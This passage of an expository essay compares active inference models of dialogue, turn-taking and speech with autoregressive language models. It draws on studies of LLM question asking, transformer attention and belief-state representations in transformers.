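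Sharing only observations wouldn't transfer easily as a remedy to the 2020 conversations, because neither agent there has observed anything except words, and they would have nothing to say. That would prevent the *folie à deux*, but it would also prevent the confident agent from teaching, because everything it knows about the scene is a prior belief. People pass on much that they didn't observe themselves, and they often say where they got it. A listener who knew that two opinions came from the same rumour could count it only once, but none of these models represents the source of a belief.

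### Who is talking

The 2020 agents take scripted turns and don't represent who is speaking. Friston and colleagues suggest that a better model would include agency among its hidden states.

Turns can arise more simply, at least in song. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (Lundh, 2026), a review of the textbook of the same name by Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, quotes the book's account of two birds with similar models. A bird that hears the song it predicts doesn't need to sing. If the other bird stops, the silence is a prediction error, and the listener takes over. This works when both birds are producing the same song, but it is less obvious how it would get a question answered, since the person asking usually can't supply the answer.

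In the 2026 model of fluent speech by Parr and colleagues, the agent infers who is speaking. It has hidden states for whether another person is present and for who is talking (itself, the other person, both or neither). When the agent speaks, it receives a sound and two sensations from its own body, which stand for airflow and the position of the throat and mouth. Each speech sound has its own pair of sensations. A sound that matches the sensations probably came from the agent, and a sound without them from someone else.

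The researchers tested the simulated agent in three settings. When it was alone, the agent quickly inferred that it was talking to itself. With a silent companion, it briefly considered during the pauses between words that the other person might be about to speak, but its confidence returned when it resumed speaking. When the other person did the talking, the agent was confused at first, but by the fifth time step it had inferred that it was listening and was identifying the words correctly.

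When Parr and colleagues made the link between words and sounds very unreliable, the agent gave more weight to the possibility that both people were talking, but its bodily sensations also helped it continue to speak fluently. Its listening suffered much more because it didn't have those sensations while listening.

This solves how the agent recognises who is talking, but not how it decides when to talk. The agent can start or stop speaking, and it expects that the other person may interrupt or fall silent. In these simulations, however, the researchers decided the turns by setting the agent's prior probability of choosing to speak to 1 when it was supposed to talk and to 0 when it was supposed to listen.

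The 2026 agent's made-up words carry no meaning, and Parr and colleagues call this separation of speech from meaning the biggest limitation of the work. The 2020 agents can ask about a red square and understand the reply, but unlike the 2026 agent, they can't tell their own voice from anyone else's. Parr and colleagues suggest adding slower levels above the words, which is broadly how the 2020 model represents its topics and questions, but they leave that for later work.

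## How this account compares with statistical language models

The simulated speakers described so far have tiny languages, and researchers gave them most of their knowledge. Large language models such as GPT-5 instead learn from huge amounts of text. They are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token (a word or part of a word) directly from the tokens before it.

For a text of T tokens, the surprise under such a model is a sum over the tokens:

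−ln p(o₁, …, o_T) = − Σₜ ln p(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to reduce its total surprise over the training text. The model can calculate this surprise exactly because it has no explicit hidden states to sum over, whereas active inference agents have to use free energy, an upper bound on surprise.

A language model learns its parameters in training, and they normally stay fixed during a conversation, as they do in the 2020 model. The text it predicts from grows as the conversation continues. If a flatmate says there is no milk, an agent like those in the 2020 model would change its probability for a variable that stands for milk. A language model has no built-in variable for milk, and the flatmate's words are simply added to the text it uses to predict what comes next.

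A language model usually draws each token from its predicted probabilities, without first scoring possible questions as the 2020 agent does. However, developers often train these models further to give useful replies, and "reasoning" models can compare several questions in written intermediate steps before asking one.

### The criticisms of 2020

Friston and colleagues objected that the language-processing networks of the time "limit themselves to learning associations" between inputs and outputs. Their examples included BERT, a transformer from 2018. They considered systems that generate dialogue closer to their own work, but criticised these systems' objectives for not accounting for the future, which led to repeated words and replies that closed off the conversation.

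Parr and his co-authors' harshest criticism was that work which doesn't deal explicitly with belief updating "cannot be used to create artefacts that communicate". They were writing about computational neurolinguistics, which models how the brain processes language. Their example was speech recognition, where turning sound into a list of words does not amount to understanding. They didn't mention language models by name, but the criticism seems to cover them too, since they have no explicit beliefs to update.

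The phrase "learning associations" describes how a network learns, but doesn't clearly limit what it can do once trained. For example, to predict whether "Yes" or "No" will follow "Is a red triangle above?", a network has to take account of everything said about the scene so far. The criticism that language models ignore the future is easier to test, because researchers have since had them play much the same game as the 2020 agents.

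### Language models that ask questions

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, had language models identify a target city among the world's 40 most populous by asking up to 30 yes-or-no questions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered the questions and crossed cities off the list. The guesser could see which cities were still possible in one condition, but only the conversation in the other. Each model played 120 games per condition, three for each city.

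| Guesser | Reasoning | Games won with the list | Games won without the list | Average turns without the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 100% | 81% | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77% | 8% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 100% | 94% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | 100% | 10% | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 100% | 93% | 14.9 |

The condition with the list is the fairer comparison with the 2020 agent, which always has all 16 possible scenes available. With the list, the best guesser, Qwen3-30B with reasoning, needed 7.1 turns on average and gained 0.78 bits of information per turn. Halving the candidates with each question would identify any of the 40 cities in five or six questions. The 2020 agent gained one bit from each of its four questions, but its game was much easier. The scenes divide evenly in half, and there are only 24 possible questions to score.

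Without the list, the Qwen models did far better with reasoning than without it, while Llama did fairly well even without reasoning. Models sometimes failed despite asking good questions. Without reasoning or the list, Qwen3-8B gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify a city, which corresponds to between one and two remaining candidates, yet it won only 8% of its games. It couldn't see the list, so it couldn't determine how few candidates were left.

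These are small models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested stronger ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, on problems missing a known number of facts. For example, suppose an animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Three more facts are always enough to identify it: whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. Knowing that it has gills is enough to identify the shark, but identifying the penguin takes all three facts.

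In logic puzzles of this kind, the models almost always recognised that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time on average, and they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model picked out exactly the right facts in more than 40% of puzzles with two missing, or 20% with three. The models solved the puzzles when the researchers gave them the missing facts, so the difficulty lay in asking for those facts. They often stopped asking too early, but a useless first question did little harm if the second was useful. For 12 of 14 models, it lowered how often they gathered enough information by no more than five percentage points.

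Huang and colleagues also had models play ordinary Twenty Questions, where they could ask anything. Uncertainty about the target fell quickly at first and then levelled off, because the models had trouble telling apart the similar candidates that remained. The researchers then gave the same finished conversations to different models and asked each to name the target. Stronger models did better, so some of the original failures came from using the answers poorly. The 2020 agent uses a single set of beliefs both to choose questions and to reach a conclusion, but in language models these seem to be partly separate skills.

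The claim that systems without explicit beliefs can't hold forward-looking conversations is therefore out of date. The narrower criticism that language models misjudge how much they don't know still holds. The 2020 agent avoids this mistake by scoring every available question against every possible scene, but that would be impossible in an open-ended conversation.

Whether language models are "artefacts that communicate" depends partly on the definition of communication. The 2020 paper treats communication as the alignment of beliefs, and a guesser that eventually names the right city has aligned with its partner on the point that matters. If communication requires explicit probabilities over hidden states, language models fail by definition, regardless of how they perform in a game.

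### Meaning and action

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue that living creatures learn their generative models by acting and observing the results, which ties the models to the body and the world, while generative AI learns passively from data. A tea drinker who shakes a milk carton is testing a belief about the milk, whereas a language model is only trained on text about people shaking cartons. Pezzulo and colleagues consider this kind of testing essential to genuine understanding.

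If meaning rests on action, the 2020 agents do no better than language models, even though that argument and the agents come from the same research programme. The agents have never seen or moved a red square, and in pure communication they have no world to act on. For them, "red" names a state that affects only which words they say and expect to hear.

A newer model from the same programme connects words with actions. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2026), in *The active construction of past episodes*, simulate a walker at a fork in an unfamiliar path. One branch leads home, the other is flooded, and a signpost a short way back shows which is which. In their example, the walker goes back to the signpost and then takes the right-hand path home. When asked about its first move, it answers that it was unsure of the route and went back to find out. The same hidden state determines both the way home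 and the word "left" or "right" in the answer, so these words refer to something the agent has dealt with. But its language consists of a few sentence patterns with slots for alternative words.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues had taken a more favourable view of language models in *Predictive Minds* (2023), arguing that the models fit active inference except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the results. They expected that this loop might soon close, which could give the models a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world. On this view, better engineering could remove the difference that Pezzulo and Parr emphasise.

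Engineers have since built systems in which a model's output affects much of its later input within a task. Even in the guessing games, what a model reads next depends on what it asked. Agents that write code, run it and read the error messages go further, because the feedback comes from a computer running the code rather than from another speaker. Usually, though, what an agent finds out during a task is added to the text it reads and doesn't change its parameters.

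Training can reward a model for the results of its actions, so that those results shape its parameters. Pedrozo and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained on word games. Without the list of cities, it won 78% of its games, compared with 81% for the original, but took 17.2 turns instead of 18.7. These differences are small and come from one small model. Results from a city-guessing game are also weak evidence about whether a model that had worked in a kitchen would understand "milk" better than one that had only read about it.

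### Two kinds of memory

In *Beyond Markov* (2025), Parr, Pezzulo and Friston asked what the success of transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, could contribute to theories of the brain. They started from the premise that language needs memory. A sequence is Markovian if, once you know its present state, knowing its past doesn't help you predict its future. Words don't form such a sequence, because what follows "the carton is" may depend on something a flatmate said three sentences earlier.

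A deep temporal model can store "we are out of milk" at its slow upper level and use it to predict words at the lower level. An autoregressive model instead predicts each word from the earlier words themselves. A transformer does this through attention, which Millière (2025) describes in *Transformers* as selective focus on the relationships between different elements of a sequence.

The network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives it a position in a space. From these it computes a "query" vector *q* for the current position and a "key" vector *k* for each position it can look at. The weight it gives to position *j* depends on how well the key there matches the query:

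weightⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the vectors, and the weights add up to one. The network then combines information from all these positions according to their weights, so "out of milk" can have more influence than the words right next to the gap. Parr and his co-authors attribute much of transformers' success to the embedding space, because its distances help attention find relevant words, not merely recent ones.

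Parr and his co-authors faced a puzzle because words are separate categories with no obvious distances between them. In a commentary on the article, Kiefer suggested that the distances come from the way one state leads to another. If you can only get from one state to another by passing through a third, the first two are further apart. Parr and his co-authors think embeddings may capture such distances.

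In *Dissociating model architectures from inference computations*, Noor Sajid, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, and Medrano (2025) argue that a model's architecture need not determine how it uses context. They ran a small transformer, Gemma-2B, on *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and measured how the surprisal of each word changed as they gave the model more of the preceding text, up to 250 tokens. They added tokens one at a time in one analysis. In the other, they repeatedly doubled the context to imitate a deep temporal model whose higher levels cover longer stretches.

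Distant tokens affected the predictions much less than near ones, and their effects overlapped a great deal. The 250 context lengths produced only about 70 independent patterns of change. This is consistent with the idea that a few summaries of the distant past could replace much of the word-by-word record. But the researchers imposed the doubling themselves, so the result doesn't show that the transformer itself works on several timescales.

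*Beyond Markov* also asked whether next-word prediction is the most effective way to learn language. Taniguchi argues in *Beyond Individuals* (2025) that it is. He argues that language combines the observations of many people who each see only part of the world, so learning to predict it means learning a collective model of that world. In terms of the 2024 simulations, a language model would have the reports of all three lookouts but no view of the horizon itself.

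This is a plausible explanation of how so much can be learned from text. It doesn't establish that prediction is the *most* effective way to learn, and Taniguchi offers no experiment comparing prediction with another method. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs, though they also see, touch and ask for things.

### What summing out the hidden states loses

In *Closing the box*, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2025) respond to the commentaries and accept that the two kinds of model may be equivalent. Summing over the hidden states of a deep temporal model turns it into an autoregressive one. They show this with diagrams in which they draw a box around part of the model and merge everything inside it, hence the title.

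In the milk example, suppose the tea drinker asks two flatmates in turn, there is a 50% chance of milk, and each flatmate independently says "Yes" 95% of the time if there is milk and 5% of the time if there isn't. After one "Yes", the probability of milk is 95%, so the probability of a second "Yes" is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. A model that stored only the rule that "Yes" follows "Yes" 90.5% of the time would make the same prediction without representing milk.

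But other hidden causes lead to the same rule. Suppose there is milk only 45% of the time, and each flatmate says "Yes" about 99.7% of the time when there is milk and 9.3% when there isn't. A second "Yes" still follows the first 90.5% of the time, so you can't tell from the rule which hidden causes produced it. This illustrates Parr and colleagues' conclusion that transformers learn "the kernels, not the parameters" of a generative model. A kernel, in their sense, maps past data to new data without referring to hidden states. They write that you can derive the kernels from the parameters but not the other way round.

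This matters much more to scientists who want to explain the brain than to engineers who only want good predictions. Without the parameters, scientists can't state prior beliefs about them or use Bayesian model selection to compare hypotheses about the model's structure. That would rule out the test proposed in 2020 of whether the brain keeps syntax and semantics separate.

The loss may also be smaller than the slogan suggests. In the milk example, a third flatmate would help distinguish the two stories, because the probability of three "Yes" answers in a row is 42.9% in the first and 44.7% in the second. A rule learned from longer conversations therefore contains more information about the hidden causes, although recovering them from ordinary language would be far harder.

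Parr and colleagues think it reasonable to say that brains use both deep temporal models and autoregressive models. They suggest that a brain that solves deep temporal models directly should have relatively sparse connections between regions that work on different timescales, while one that uses autoregressive models should have dense connections within a level. Anatomists have found both patterns.

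A network without the parameters can also still have the beliefs. To predict well, it has to track whatever the past implies about the future, which in the milk example is the probability that there is milk. Shai and colleagues tested this idea in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) by training transformers to predict the next token in sequences from simple processes with known hidden states. They could then read the correct Bayesian beliefs about those states from the networks' internal activity, using only a linear mapping.

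So a network that learns only to predict tokens can develop something very like the hand-built beliefs in the 2020 model. However, the researchers knew the hidden states behind their data in advance, and nobody has a list of those behind ordinary conversation. The 2020 question game would be a good next test because it uses real phrases and every factor behind them is known.
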